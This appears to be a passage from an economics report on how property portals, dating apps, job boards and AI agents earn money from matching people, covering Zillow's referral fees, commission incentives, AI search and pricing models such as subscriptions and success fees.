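Agents can afford to pay more for the 500 enquiries than for the 1,000, but a portal that charges per enquiry, like the job board paid by the click, has to double its price to keep its revenue level. A portal that charges a fee at closing keeps the same revenue without changing its price, and would earn $210,000 if better matching also produced ten more sales.

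Zillow's chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, says that Preferred enquiries bring in 35% more revenue each than enquiries under the older system. Some of the increase probably comes from better agents closing more sales, rather than from the fee. Zillow chooses which agents can join and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives those who perform well a larger share of enquiries.

The change is costly at first because Zillow has to wait for sales to close. Zillow expects it to cut residential revenue growth by 9 to 10 percentage points in the fourth quarter of 2026. The company also now shares the agents' risk that a buyer gives up, for instance because mortgage rates rise.

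### Whether unfinished searches bring in the money

Zillow's portals had about 9.6 billion visits in 2025, according to its annual report. Americans bought 4.8 million homes that year, and more than 17 million households moved to a new rental. Even if every household that moved used Zillow, that is about 440 visits each. A buyer who searches for another month adds visits but not a second commission. Zillow earned only about $15 million in the third quarter from sources other than home sales, rentals and mortgages, so it can't be earning much from page views alone.

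Bad matches also produce little repeat business in housing. Someone who regrets a first date can return to a dating app the next day, but moving again is expensive, and most people buy only a few homes in their lives. A completed purchase may bring more business, because the buyer may also have a home to sell. Zillow reports that 57% of sellers are buying at the same time.

Rentals come closer to the conflict of interest in dating apps. Zillow charges renters $35 for an application that they can send to any number of participating landlords for one month, so those still looking after that may have to pay again. Landlords pay much more in total, and they advertise because they have empty homes. Zillow's annual report links higher vacancy rates to stronger demand for rental advertising.

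Even so, faster matching may reduce the portal's revenue only a little. Suppose half the tenants in a building of 300 flats leave each year, which is 12 or 13 a month. If a flat takes two months to fill, 25 are empty at any time. If better matching cuts that to one month, 12 or 13 are empty, so the manager still has flats to advertise every month. She might choose a cheaper package but is unlikely to stop advertising. Zillow also lets some landlords pay per signed lease, so it doesn't earn more from them when a flat takes longer to fill.

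For home sales, the size of the commission affects a portal's revenue far more than the length of the search. At a 35% share, Zillow earns $3,500 from the $10,000 commission in the example. If buyers found homes twice as fast, Zillow would earn the same amount sooner. If the commission fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, it would earn $2,100, or 40% less, from the same match.

### How commissions influence agents

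Buyers' agents have sometimes had a reason to avoid homes that would have suited their clients. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Sellers offered a commission to whichever agent brought the buyer. Homes with a lower commission were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so. The economists attribute this to buyers' agents steering clients away from those homes. They conclude that it isn't explained by sellers being in less of a hurry or by sellers' own agents making less effort.

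On a $400,000 home, cutting the commission offered to the buyer's agent from 2.5% to 2% saves the seller $2,000 and reduces the agent's pay by the same amount. If two homes would suit her client equally well, the agent has a reason to steer the client toward the one offering 2.5%. Online search weakens this steering because buyers can find the other home themselves and ask to see it.

Commissions also affect the advice that sellers get. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes near Chicago that agents sold for clients with those they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer, after controlling for many of the homes' characteristics. On a $400,000 home, 3.7% is $14,800. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only $222 more if a client waited for that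 higher price, but would keep the full $14,800 if the home were her own.

A fee paid at closing can create the opposite problem to a dating subscription. A longer search takes more of the agent's time, so she has a reason to prefer a quick sale even when waiting would bring a better match. A portal that takes a share of her commission has the same interest in a quick sale.

Agents do help owners sell faster. *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, 2009) examined sales in Madison, Wisconsin, where owners could advertise on a local website instead of hiring an agent. Sellers who used an agent and the agents' shared database sold sooner, but the economists found no evidence that they got a significantly higher price. For a patient seller, avoiding the commission could therefore be worth the longer wait.

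Zillow has its own motive to steer buyers because it also sells mortgages. Its *Program Standards* sets Preferred agents a target for mortgage pre-approvals. Plaintiffs allege in the *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Zillow unlawfully steers buyers to its own loans. Zillow has asked the court to dismiss the case. It points out that customers of Preferred agents complete a purchase 1.9 times as often when they have also been in touch with its lending arm. But people who have contacted a lender are probably closer to buying anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the loans help.

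If Zillow gives fewer enquiries to an agent who closes many sales but misses the mortgage target, some buyers will get a less suitable agent. This would resemble the freelance marketplace's practice of putting premium members first. An outsider could test for it by checking whether, among agents with similar sales records, those who meet the target receive more enquiries.

### Since the commission settlement

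In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the American agents' trade body, settled lawsuits over commissions. Sellers can no longer advertise a commission for buyers' agents in the shared listing databases, and buyers must agree their agent's pay in writing before touring a home. The agent can't collect more than the agreed amount, so she earns nothing extra by favouring sellers who offer higher commissions.

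The incentive to avoid some homes may have moved to the buyer. If she has promised her agent 2.5% and the seller will contribute only 1%, she owes the other 1.5%, or $6,000 on a $400,000 home. Fortune (2024) reported before the change that buyers might make lower offers in such cases. However, the buyer now knows the cost and can bargain over it.

Commissions remain large. Zillow estimates that commissions on existing homes totaled $108 billion in 2025. That is $22,500 a home even when divided among all 4.8 million homes sold that year, including new ones. Some buyers have found alternatives to percentage commissions. Michigan Public's *Homebuyers and sellers say agents' cuts are too big* (2025) describes a man in Georgia who paid his agent a flat $10,000. That is less than a 2.5% commission only if the home costs more than $400,000.

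Stephen Brobeck and Wendy Gilch of the Consumer Policy Center, an American research group, argue that portals' referral fees help keep commissions high. Suppose an agent won't take on a client unless she takes home at least $4,000, and her brokerage keeps 30% of each commission. Without a referral fee, she could accept a commission of about $5,700. If Zillow first takes 35%, she needs about $8,800.

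Zillow replies that agents pay the referral fee as a marketing expense, and that commission rates in 2025 didn't differ significantly between Preferred agents and others. But if agents quote all their clients the same rate and watch what their competitors charge, referral fees could raise commissions throughout a market without creating a gap between the two groups. A better test would compare how commissions changed in cities where Preferred expanded early with how they changed in cities where it expanded late.

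### The dispute over listings

A portal can't sell enquiries about homes it isn't allowed to show. Most American portals get their listings from multiple listing services, the more than 500 regional databases in which competing agents share details of homes for sale. Compass, the largest American residential brokerage, wants to market some homes privately before the public sees them.

A brokerage can profit from a private sale even when the seller gets a lower price. Suppose each interested buyer would offer between $380,000 and $420,000, with all amounts equally likely. The best of two offers averages about $406,700, and the best of eight about $415,600, so the seller gains about $8,900 on average from having eight offers instead of two. At a 2.5% commission, the brokerage loses only about $220 from the lower price. If private marketing lets it represent the buyer as well, it earns a second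 commission of about $10,000.

Compass and Zillow have published conflicting estimates of how selling privately affects prices. Compass claims that private listings sell for 4.6% more (Williams, *Compass Releases New Study on Private Listings, Touting Larger Price Premium*, 2026), while Zillow claims that off-market sellers lost over $1.3 billion (Garza, *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion. Reality Is Always Messier*, 2026). Each company's estimate supports its own business, and sellers weren't assigned to one method at random. A seller who receives a high private offer may accept it, while one who doesn't goes on to the open market, which would make private sales look better than they are. Sales outside the databases may also include homes that relatives buy cheaply, which would make off-market sales look worse than they are.

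In 2025 Zillow announced it would reject listings that agents had first marketed only to a restricted group. Compass sued, but in February 2026 a federal judge in New York declined to block the policy, saying Compass hadn't shown that Zillow had a monopoly in online home search. Compass then dropped the case, and Zillow began enforcing the policy everywhere except Chicago.

The Chicago listing service, Midwest Real Estate Data (MRED), told Zillow that its rules forbid portals from filtering out listings by brokerage. In May 2026, MRED cut Zillow off from roughly 43,000 listings for two days, until Zillow obtained a court order restoring them. In September, another judge lifted that order and sent the dispute to arbitration, reasoning that Zillow could keep its access by not enforcing its ban (Claims Journal, *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed*, 2026).

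The conflict has spread beyond Chicago. Realtracs, another listing service that had partnered with Compass, also threatened to cut Zillow off but made a deal with it in August (Williams, 2026, *Realtracs and Zillow Strike Deal to Avoid Listing Shut-Off*). In July, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked Compass and MRED to explain their private listing network (Han, 2026, *House subcommittee probes Compass MRED private listing network*).

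Compass and Zillow can both make homes harder to find, Compass by marketing a home privately and Zillow by banning that home from its site afterwards. Zillow's policy may help buyers in the long run if it persuades sellers to advertise openly, but it also protects Zillow's supply of enquiries.

Zillow has started paying for early access too. According to Real Estate News (2026), its Preview service shows homes before they officially go on sale. If an enquiry about one of these homes leads to a purchase through a Preferred agent, the listing agent gets 10% of the buyer's agent's commission. In the earlier example, that is $1,000 of the $3,500 Zillow would collect. Zillow gives up this much of its fee because whoever controls the listing can withhold it, which implies that its income doesn't come mainly from keeping buyers searching.

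Control of advertising also matters in rentals. The FTC alleged that Zillow paid Redfin, a smaller rival, $100 million to leave the rental advertising market. Redfin agreed to re-enter the market in a settlement that ended the case, according to Law360's *Zillow Avoids Trial As Redfin Agrees 'To Reenter Market'*.

### When more listings make matching harder

Putting more homes on one site doesn't always make search easier. Netessine and Li (2020) studied a holiday-rental platform that added a large batch of listings from other sites at once, which let them separate the effect of a larger market from the ordinary growth of a popular one (*Higher Market Thickness Reduces Matching Rate in Online Platforms*). They found that doubling the size of the market reduced matches by 5.6% relative to the number of people using it. A likely reason is that travellers have more homes to look through and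 more chances to enquire about one that isn't available.

The platform still gains from growing. If the numbers of travellers and homes both double and the matching rate falls by 5.6%, bookings rise by about 89% instead of 100%. Better search could recover the difference, which would add about 6% to bookings and to the revenue of a platform that takes a percentage of each one. Such a platform therefore has a direct reason to help travellers choose. It also doesn't need failed matches to bring travellers back, because they return when they want another holiday.

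### What AI search has changed so far

Zillow had made its AI Mode available to all signed-in users by November 2026, and Redfin released an app for searching homes inside ChatGPT in February. Portals are also building AI for the people who pay them. Zillow gives agents call summaries, suggested messages and automatic routing of enquiries, while an AI assistant answers renters for property managers. Zoopla's chief executive suggests that the company is using AI "more meaningfully" for agents, as Shoffman reports in *Zoopla signals AI-led future for agents as it returns to profit* (2026).

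Zillow's results don't yet show clearly whether AI is helping or hurting its revenue. Revenue growth slowed from 18% in the second quarter to 7% in the third, and the company expects roughly none in the fourth, but mortgage rates also rose by almost a percentage point between July and early October. Wacksman argues that housing is especially hard for general-purpose AI to disrupt because purchases are rare, local and heavily regulated. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his point about regulation is reasonable because an AI system that finds the right home still can't complete the purchase.

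Better search threatens Zillow's older model, selling enquiries, more than its newer one, in which it is paid at closing. If AI leads a buyer straight to a home she would once have reached on her third enquiry, Zillow sells two fewer enquiries under the older model but earns the same amount under the newer one.

Paid prominence could become a bigger problem as AI shortens the list of homes a buyer sees. Zillow's Preview listings already get a boost in search results. In a list of 40 homes, moving one to the top pushes the others down a place, and a patient buyer can still find them. If an AI system recommends only five, the same boost can push the home that would have suited her best off the list, and she won't know it was available.

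## Judging what AI agents and new entrants would change

An AI system that narrows a buyer's search to five homes may pick different homes depending on which company supplies the system. In the cases so far, the platform owned the better matching technology and could decide how much of it to use. Users can also get better matching from outside the platform, through a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a start-up that does the matching itself.

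Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on early in markets such as dating, hiring and housing, where people already rely on human agents or on platforms built to overcome search frictions. Searching takes people less effort because an agent can read thousands of profiles or listings for them. Agents also make preferences easier to state. A home buyer can describe what she wants in a paragraph, and the agent may notice that she keeps choosing homes with large windows near parks and ask whether light and green space matter to her.

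Agents can also ask questions that people avoid. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave, because the employer can infer something from the question. If every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, employers can't infer anything about a particular applicant from the questions.

The economists also expect it to become easier to verify who someone is, but this is the least certain of the three savings because agents can imitate people too. A platform can require users to log in, but someone it bans can open another account. One proposed remedy is to scan people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person, but this would make a large difference only if very many people signed up.

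### Who supplies the agent

Shahidi and colleagues use the term "bowling-shoe" agent for one that the platform provides, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend their customers. The alternative is a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions and data from site to site.

| | Supplied by the platform | Brought by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Where it searches | One platform | Any site that lets it in |
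| What it knows best | The platform's private data | What the user wants and has done elsewhere |
| Effort for the user | Very little | Some setting up, and perhaps a subscription |
| Main risk | It steers the user toward options that pay the platform | Platforms slow it down or shut it out |

A platform's agent can serve users badly even if it doesn't steer them, because it considers only the platform's own listings. Suppose four portals each have ten homes that meet a buyer's basic requirements, and each home is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with all values equally likely. The best home on one portal is worth 91 on average, compared with 98 for the best across all four.

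An agent that the user brings to a platform won't automatically act in the user's interest either. Few people will build their own, so most will use one supplied by a company that also needs revenue.

### Where platforms could lose revenue

Advertising revenue is the most obvious loss for platforms. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist advertisements that contain no useful information. Agents can also generate views and clicks without a person behind them, which makes views and clicks worth less to advertisers. Match Group would lose little, since it earns so little from advertising. Job boards and property portals that sell prominent placement have more to lose.

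Products that save users effort would lose value as well. In the earlier Tinder example, a woman has 1,000 men in her queue, 50 of whom have liked her, and she likes one man in five. An agent that knows her taste could go through the whole queue, like the 200 men she would choose, and find all ten mutual matches, so she wouldn't need to pay to see who had liked her. If free likes were limited to 50 a day, the agent would still finish in four days.

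Agents would similarly reduce the value of paid priority. A place near the front of a woman's queue is worth nothing if her agent reads the whole queue. The advertisements in the freelance marketplace reduced hiring because employers had limited attention. Agents that read every page of results could undo that harm, but they could also remove much of the premium membership's value.

Agents could also shorten subscriptions without finding anyone a better match. Suppose the average subscriber in the $20-a-month example pays for five months but stops looking after four. An agent that cancelled after the fourth month would cost the app $20 of the $100 it earns per subscriber, as much as doubling the match rate did. An agent that told users their true chances would also take away the income that Gieselmann's platform earns from overconfident users.

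An agent can search several platforms at once with little extra effort, so a user can try a small app without neglecting a big one. This weakens the advantage of a large network, although the small app can still offer matches only with its own members.

Agents might even match people without any existing platform. Shahidi and colleagues suggest using deferred acceptance, a method economists have known since 1962. Each jobseeker's agent applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of vacancies, and rejects the rest, whose agents then apply to their next choices. An employer may drop an earlier applicant for one it prefers. The process stops when every jobseeker either has a place or has nowhere left to apply. No jobseeker and employer would then both prefer each other to the matches they have.

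The method needs long rankings, which people find tiring to produce. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* summarises an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton in which people described the job they wanted in a few paragraphs and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. An AI system that worked from the descriptions handled long lists much better.

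Somebody would still have to run such a system and could charge for it, so it may become a new platform itself. The agents also need to know which jobs, homes or people are available. This is easiest in hiring, where many employers advertise vacancies on their own websites, and harder in housing, where brokerages and listing services control the data. It is hardest in dating, because few single people publish a profile outside the apps.

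### How incumbents have responded

Indeed's app inside ChatGPT lets users search for jobs in their own words, but Indeed keeps the most valuable step, the application, on its own site. It also doesn't share users' contact details or application history. The app was available in more than 50 countries by April 2026, according to IT Brief Australia's *Indeed launches job search app in ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Indeed integrates job search into ChatGPT with new in-app experience* reports that Indeed's matching draws on more than 350 million profiles, which a newcomer would struggle to copy.

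Upwork launched a ChatGPT app on April 9, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Upwork Integrates Work Marketplace into ChatGPT, Streamlining Talent Hiring*. *Upwork Launches ChatGPT Hiring App, Bringing Talent Into AI Workflows* says a business can outline a project, find workers and draft a job post without leaving the chat. Upwork takes a share of workers' earnings, and it still collects that share when the search happens elsewhere, as long as the hire goes through its marketplace.

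A job board paid by the click is in a weaker position. Suppose jobseekers read vacancies inside an assistant and click only on those they intend to apply for, so that a hire takes 20 clicks instead of 100. At $1.50 a click, the board's revenue per hire falls from $150 to $30. Bids would have to rise to $7.50 a click to make up the loss, and that might take a long time.

ChatGPT also has its own job search, which combines listings from Indeed, Upwork, the job-advertising company Appcast and the wider web. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform with job search*, it began in the United States, and people still apply on the original sites. But OpenAI decides which vacancy comes first. If employers start paying to have their vacancies listed first, money that now goes to the job boards could go to OpenAI.

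Job boards face a similar problem with company reviews. *Job seekers are asking ChatGPT what it’s really like to work* (Stoller, 2026) describes candidates using AI to find out what employees think of a company. According to Indeed figures that Jornal 24 Horas (2026) reports in *ChatGPT já influencia como candidatos escolhem empresas*, about 70% of candidates now research employers this way, and sites such as Glassdoor and Indeed supply about 40% of the sources that AI tools cite on company culture. Indeed has an interest in publishing these figures because they make its reviews look important to employers. If the figures are roughly right, AI assistants depend heavily on review sites while giving candidates less reason to visit them.

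Other companies restrict agents. Shahidi and colleagues cite Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants and set boundaries for AI agents in 2025. The same year, Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, introduced a way for sites to charge AI systems that read their pages. Neither is a matching platform, but a job board or portal could use the same methods. Blocking is hard to enforce, though, because a capable agent can browse like a human or run on the user's own device.

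Platforms have a legitimate argument for restricting AI agents' access to their listings. They pay to collect and check the listings, and may stop investing in them if agents can take the data for free. But the restriction also keeps out anyone who would compare a platform with its rivals. Dating apps have a further reason to restrict access, because their members didn't agree to let other people's agents copy their profiles.

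Platforms have an option between blocking agents and giving them unrestricted access. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*, reports that websites can now offer ChatGPT's browser ready-made tools for searching and completing tasks on a page. A portal could provide a tool for booking a viewing but not one for downloading every listing.

Platforms can also supply agents themselves. Upwork's agent, Uma, helps clients define projects and draw up contracts. Grindr's chief executive told Marketplace that its Edge upgrade works "like a concierge almost". Edge also changes how Grindr charges, because it sells the result of a search. An outside agent might otherwise do that search for free, so Grindr has a strong reason to keep such agents out.

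### When better information hurts customers

Most of these defences assume that agents help users at the platform's expense. *Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether they do depends on whether they make search easier or more informative. The model, from researchers mostly at Microsoft, covers markets where customers choose businesses and the businesses never refuse, such as hiring a caterer.

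Customers arrive one after another. Each can pay a search cost c to check whether a business fits her needs, for instance whether it is free on the right date. Only after buying does she learn whether she is satisfied. A marketplace records the results and passes them on to later customers, who use them to decide whom to check. A customer who gains V from a satisfactory purchase ranks each business by

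$$V\hat{Q}-P-\frac{c}{\hat{\pi}},$$

where P is the price, π̂ is the estimated chance that the business fits, and Q̂ is the estimated chance that she will be satisfied if it does. She starts with the highest score and buys from the first business that fits.

If a business's score drops to zero or below for every customer, nobody checks it again. Customers' estimates of it then never change, so they can permanently overlook a good caterer that had an unlucky start. Lower search costs raise every score, so fewer businesses are overlooked this way. Lucier and colleagues prove that lower search costs never leave customers worse off in the long run when prices are fixed. They prove the same for symmetric markets where businesses set their own prices.

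More informative search can have the opposite effect. Suppose a good caterer passes a basic check 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and customers initially think a caterer is equally likely to be good or bad. Among customers whose caterer passes, only one in five will be satisfied, whichever type the caterer is, perhaps because the others need a vegan menu. A satisfied customer gains 100, each check costs 6, and prices are zero for simplicity.

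With the basic check alone, a new caterer that fails its first check disappears, which happens to 10% of good ones. Now suppose AI agents also ask about the menu before buying, and the marketplace sees only whether a caterer passed. A good caterer now fails 82% of checks and a bad one 98%, so a single failure proves little and customers keep checking. But after seven failures in a row they give up, and 25% of good caterers start with seven failures. (A few more disappear later in both cases.)

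The marketplace can avoid this by recording why each caterer failed, so that it knows when a caterer lost a customer over the menu and not over something that matters to everyone. Lucier and colleagues prove that with such records and fixed prices, more informative search never makes customers worse off in the long run. An agent that keeps its conversations private would withhold this information, although the researchers note that totals and averages would be enough.

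A second problem arises when businesses set their own prices, and good records don't solve it. Suppose there are two caterers, checking is free, and a satisfied customer gains 100. The basic check passes 80% of caterers, and half of those would satisfy the customer. A more detailed check passes only 40%, but all of those would satisfy the customer.

| Average per customer | Basic check | Detailed check |
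|---|---|---|
| Chance that both caterers pass | 64% | 16% |
| Total value created | 48 | 64 |
| Caterers' revenue | 16 | 48 |
| Customer's gain | 32 | 16 |

The detailed check creates more value because it prevents bad purchases. But most customers who find a suitable caterer now find only one, and that caterer can charge them nearly everything the meal is worth. As a result, the customer gains half as much even though her match is better.

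In this example, a marketplace that took a percentage of each sale would triple its income by adopting the better technology. It would therefore have a strong incentive to adopt it, unlike the dating platform in the model by Antler and colleagues. So a platform's willingness to adopt better matching doesn't guarantee that users will benefit.

The model leaves out much that matters for dating and hiring. In the model, businesses can serve any number of customers, feedback is always truthful, and every agent acts in its user's interest.

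### When everyone sends an agent

Real contractors and employers can't answer unlimited enquiries. Strange Loop Canon tested the effect of this limit by simulating a marketplace in which AI agents represented customers and contractors. Each customer had a hidden set of priorities across six qualities. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, were easy to describe on a form, while others, such as repairing a historic staircase, were hard to describe.

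Customers got better matches when they described what they wanted in their own words and an AI system interpreted the text than when they filled in a form. Follow-up questions added little, at least with the instructions the agents had. Better descriptions also increased the benefit of having the platform assign contractors centrally instead of letting customers contact them one by one, especially when each contact took a lot of attention.

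The gains disappeared when every customer had an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Contractors answered only about a fifth as many requests as before. If they had answered the same number, the response rate would have been about 10%. The size of the collapse therefore depends on how the simulated contractors handled the extra requests, and real contractors might filter them better.

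Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Extra applications were useful on the job platform in Pakistan but not on the online labour market that tried a soft cap on applications. Large numbers of AI agents are more likely to do damage where employers already receive more applications than they can review.

In the simulation, introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare, because customers then contacted only the contractors they cared about most. Prices could also suit the incumbent platforms. An agent can reduce the value of a list of likes or a place at the top of a page, but employers' time would still be limited. Platforms that control access to busy people could charge agents to message them, and would earn money whether or not the messages led to matches.

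### AI matchmakers

Ditto, a dating app for students, pairs users each week with someone from their own university, according to *A new way to find a match*, Chang's (2026) report from the University of Miami. Users get one suggestion a week and have nothing to swipe through, so Ditto's business can't depend on long sessions on the app.

Starting with universities is a sensible way for a new dating app to cope with a small network. If one person in 500 would suit a particular user, 2,000 members at her university would include about four such people. The same 2,000 members spread evenly over 20 cities would include an average of only 0.2 in her city. A campus app also has less to gain from keeping students single, because many graduate and leave the app within a few years whether or not they find a partner.

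Sign-up numbers for such an app would be hard to interpret. Bwog's *No One Has A Crush On You, But You Knew That* (2026) describes a Columbia student who was curious about a mysterious text from a Ditto marketing campaign, despite suspecting that it wasn't true. People who join to find out whether someone likes them haven't shown that they want an AI matchmaker. The approach also resembles Match.com's alleged use of messages from suspicious accounts to sell subscriptions, although a misleading invitation to sign up does less harm than one to pay.

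South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) shows a party with champagne and caviar hosted by Known, another new AI dating app, where each user received an envelope naming the person the app's matchmaker had chosen. A company that hosts the first meeting can at least see whether it took place, which Tinder usually can't. But people may enjoy such a party whoever they are matched with, so their enjoyment is weak evidence that the matching works.

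Counting sign-ups, pairings or dates can't show whether an algorithm chooses well. A service that matches users weekly could test this cheaply by pairing some of them at random, provided they meet each other's basic requirements, without telling them which pairs are random. If 30% of the random pairs wanted a second date and 36% of the algorithm's pairs did, about 1,000 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A service with a few thousand active users could run the test within weeks and let outside researchers check the results.

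Independent research gives reason to expect modest results. The AI twins that Ye and colleagues built predicted liking between strangers only weakly. Strange Loop Canon summarises a theoretical paper by the economist Annie Liang, which finds that when personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person works better than searching any number of AI representations. This is because the errors in the representations build up faster than the benefit of having more of them to search. A matchmaker may therefore help more by getting people to meet than by choosing whom they meet.

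### A jobs service from an AI company

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a jobs platform to match employers with people who have AI skills. It also said it would certify 10 million Americans in using AI by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025). A spokesperson said the platform could be ready by mid-2026, and Fortune (2025) called the platform a LinkedIn rival.

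Combining the two services could create a conflict of interest. If OpenAI earned money from certificates, it could profit from ranking certified candidates higher, as the freelance marketplace did with its premium members. A certificate does deserve some weight if it predicts good work, much as a paid badge helped employers find available workers. To judge that, an employer would need to know whether certified candidates do better in the job than similar people without a certificate, which the number of certificates issued doesn't show.

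Indeed's claims about its matching have the same limitation, because the size of its database is not evidence that its ChatGPT app leads to more hires. There is better evidence for using AI in the narrower role of interviewer. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) as evidence that jobseekers can do better when an AI system interviews them than when a person does. But an employer can use an AI interviewer with any job board, so the result doesn't favour a new platform over an old one.

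### How the assistant earns its money

Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to hold down the price of AI agents, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Companies may give agents away and sell advertising, bundle them with phones or deliveries, or charge a subscription plus usage fees. Each method gives the supplier a different financial interest in the outcome of a search.

A company that sells a general assistant for a flat subscription has little reason to delay a user's job search, because someone who finds a job in the first week still wants help with her email and her tax return. A company that sells only a job-search agent is closer to a dating app, because its customer cancels when the search succeeds.

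Even a general assistant can gain from a longer search if it carries advertising, but it also risks losing the user. Suppose a user has 30 conversations a month about finding a job, and each earns the company 5 cents. Another month of searching is then worth $1.50. If her other conversations will bring in $120 over the years she is likely to stay, prolonging the search is profitable only if it raises the chance of losing her by less than 1.25 percentage points. If advertisers would pay $1 for each conversation about jobs, another month is worth $30 and the limit rises to 25 points. The incentive to prolong searches is therefore greatest in markets such as hiring and housing, where a customer is worth a lot to an advertiser.

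Usage fees reward long searches, since a company can charge more when its AI agent reads 10,000 listings than when it reads 100. The extra reading may be worth paying for, but users can't easily tell when it stops helping. Referral fees work more like Zillow's income from real estate agents. A company that is paid when the user signs a lease has no reason to keep her searching, but it has a reason to recommend the landlord who pays it most.

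OpenAI already serves businesses as well as the users searching for them. Lacsina's *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave companies verified profiles in ChatGPT, AI agents that talk to their customers, and data on how users discover them. OpenAI therefore has business customers whose interests may differ from those of the person asking the question. Accurate profiles can still help users, and none of this is evidence that ChatGPT favours these companies or prolongs anyone's search.

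Researchers could test directly whether advertising affects how an assistant handles job searches by running identical searches on its advertising-funded and paid versions. They would compare how many suitable vacancies each version finds, how many messages it takes, and whether advertisers appear more often than equally good alternatives. Both versions would have to use the same underlying model, because companies often give free users a weaker one, which can prolong a search without anyone intending it.

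## Choosing fees, measures and rules that reward good matches

A company that can find someone a lasting partner in a month will do so only if that pays at least as well as taking longer, which depends largely on how the company charges.

| Way of charging | What earns the company more | How it goes wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | Longer searches, unless the price rises with match quality | The best candidates come late | Users meet people the system could have suggested months earlier |
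| One large fee in advance | More sign-ups and less work per client | Effort stops after payment | Introductions become rarer or less suitable |
| Success fee | More matches, sooner | Quick, mediocre matches | Matches rise but fewer of them last |
| Success fee, partly refunded if the match fails | Matches that outlast the refund period | Couples claim to have split up | Reported break-ups cluster just before the deadline |

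### A subscription or a single fee

In *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, Titing Cui and Michael Hamilton model a monopoly app that can charge either a subscription or one fixed fee for the whole search. A user's chance of finding a partner is the same every month, but a match is worth less to her the longer she waits. A subscriber quits when another month is no longer worth the price, while a user who has paid the fixed fee stays until she matches or runs out of candidates.

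Suppose a match is worth $1,000 to a new user, this value falls by about 5% a month, her chance of a match is about 5% a month, and serving her costs nothing. The most profitable subscription is $25 a month. Half of users match within about 14 months, the rest give up at that point, and the app earns an average of $250 per user. The most profitable fixed fee is $500. Everyone pays it and, if candidates never run out, everyone eventually matches.

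The subscription earns half as much as the fixed fee here, and Cui and Hamilton prove that it always earns at least about 37% as much. They think this helps explain why subscriptions are so common, since subscriptions are also much easier to run. The fixed fee earns at least as much when serving users costs nothing, and the subscription earns more when costs are high enough. Yet dating apps, which cost little to run, mostly sell subscriptions, while human matchmakers, whose time is expensive, often charge a fixed sum.

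The type of fee also affects whom the app shows first. Cui and Hamilton prove that a subscription app that can tell promising candidates from hopeless ones earns the most by showing the hopeless ones first. In an example based on theirs, a user values a match at $100 and spends up to two months on the app. One month's candidates have no chance with her, and the other month's give her a 63% chance of a match. She knows only the average and will pay $50 a month. The app earns an average of $50 from her if it shows the promising candidates first and $82 if it shows them second. In the second case, she waits a month longer for the same chance of a match.

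This works only because she doesn't know the order. If she did, she would pay at most $63, the value of her chance of a match, so the app couldn't earn $82 by making her wait. Users in Wittbrodt's model know what they are paying for, which helps explain why his platform doesn't mismatch them. Telling users how an app ranks people could therefore achieve some of what changing its fee would.

The fixed fee also has a weakness, because it brings in $63 in the example whichever candidates come first. In the model, an app with a fixed fee prefers to start with the promising candidates only because each extra month of service costs it money. An AI system that costs almost nothing to run removes that reason. Cui and Hamilton acknowledge that a company paid in advance has no incentive to work for the client unless something enforces the contract.

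### What matchmakers and recruiters do

Fortune (2026) describes an American matchmaker who charges men between $35,000 and more than $100,000 for six months, depending on how easy she expects each client to be to match. Her pricing resembles the tailored fees that remove the motive for delay in Gieselmann's model. But once a client has paid, her main incentive to keep working is her reputation. Selective Search, an agency that Cui and Hamilton cite, sells a set number of introductions over a set period. Its clients can count the introductions but can't easily tell how carefully the agency chose them.

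Japanese marriage agencies often combine several fees. Toracon charges an entrance fee (¥138,800 on one plan for women), a monthly fee, and a success fee for members who find a spouse. The agencies that IBJ runs itself charge each member ¥200,000 when they marry. IBJ also sells rings, weddings, insurance and property services to couples who met through it, so it can keep earning from them after they marry.

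Contingency recruiters charge an employer only if it hires their candidate, and the fee is typically a percentage of the first year's salary. Jobseekers usually pay nothing, as under the terms of JAC International (2023), a recruiter in Japan. British law bars agencies from charging most jobseekers for finding them work. Many recruiters also promise a refund or a replacement if the new employee leaves within the first few months, but this gives them little reason to care what happens after that.

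### Paying for matches that last

Suppose a platform charges a $400 success fee and refunds half of it if the match ends within a year. If half of its matches end that early, it keeps an average of $300 per match. If 30% do, it keeps $340, so the platform earns more when its matches last.

Without the refund, the platform can earn more from a failed match than from one that lasts. If 30% of people whose match fails come back, and 40% of those find someone else, each failed match brings in another $48 on average. The refund has to be more than $48 for the platform to earn more from matches that last.

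It may have to be much larger if the platform can trade durability for speed. Suppose the platform can match 40% of its users quickly, with 70% of those matches failing within a year, or match 30% of them more carefully, with 20% failing.

| Revenue per user from a $400 fee | Quick matching | Careful matching |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | $160 | $120 |
| Half refunded | $104 | $108 |
| All refunded | $48 | $96 |

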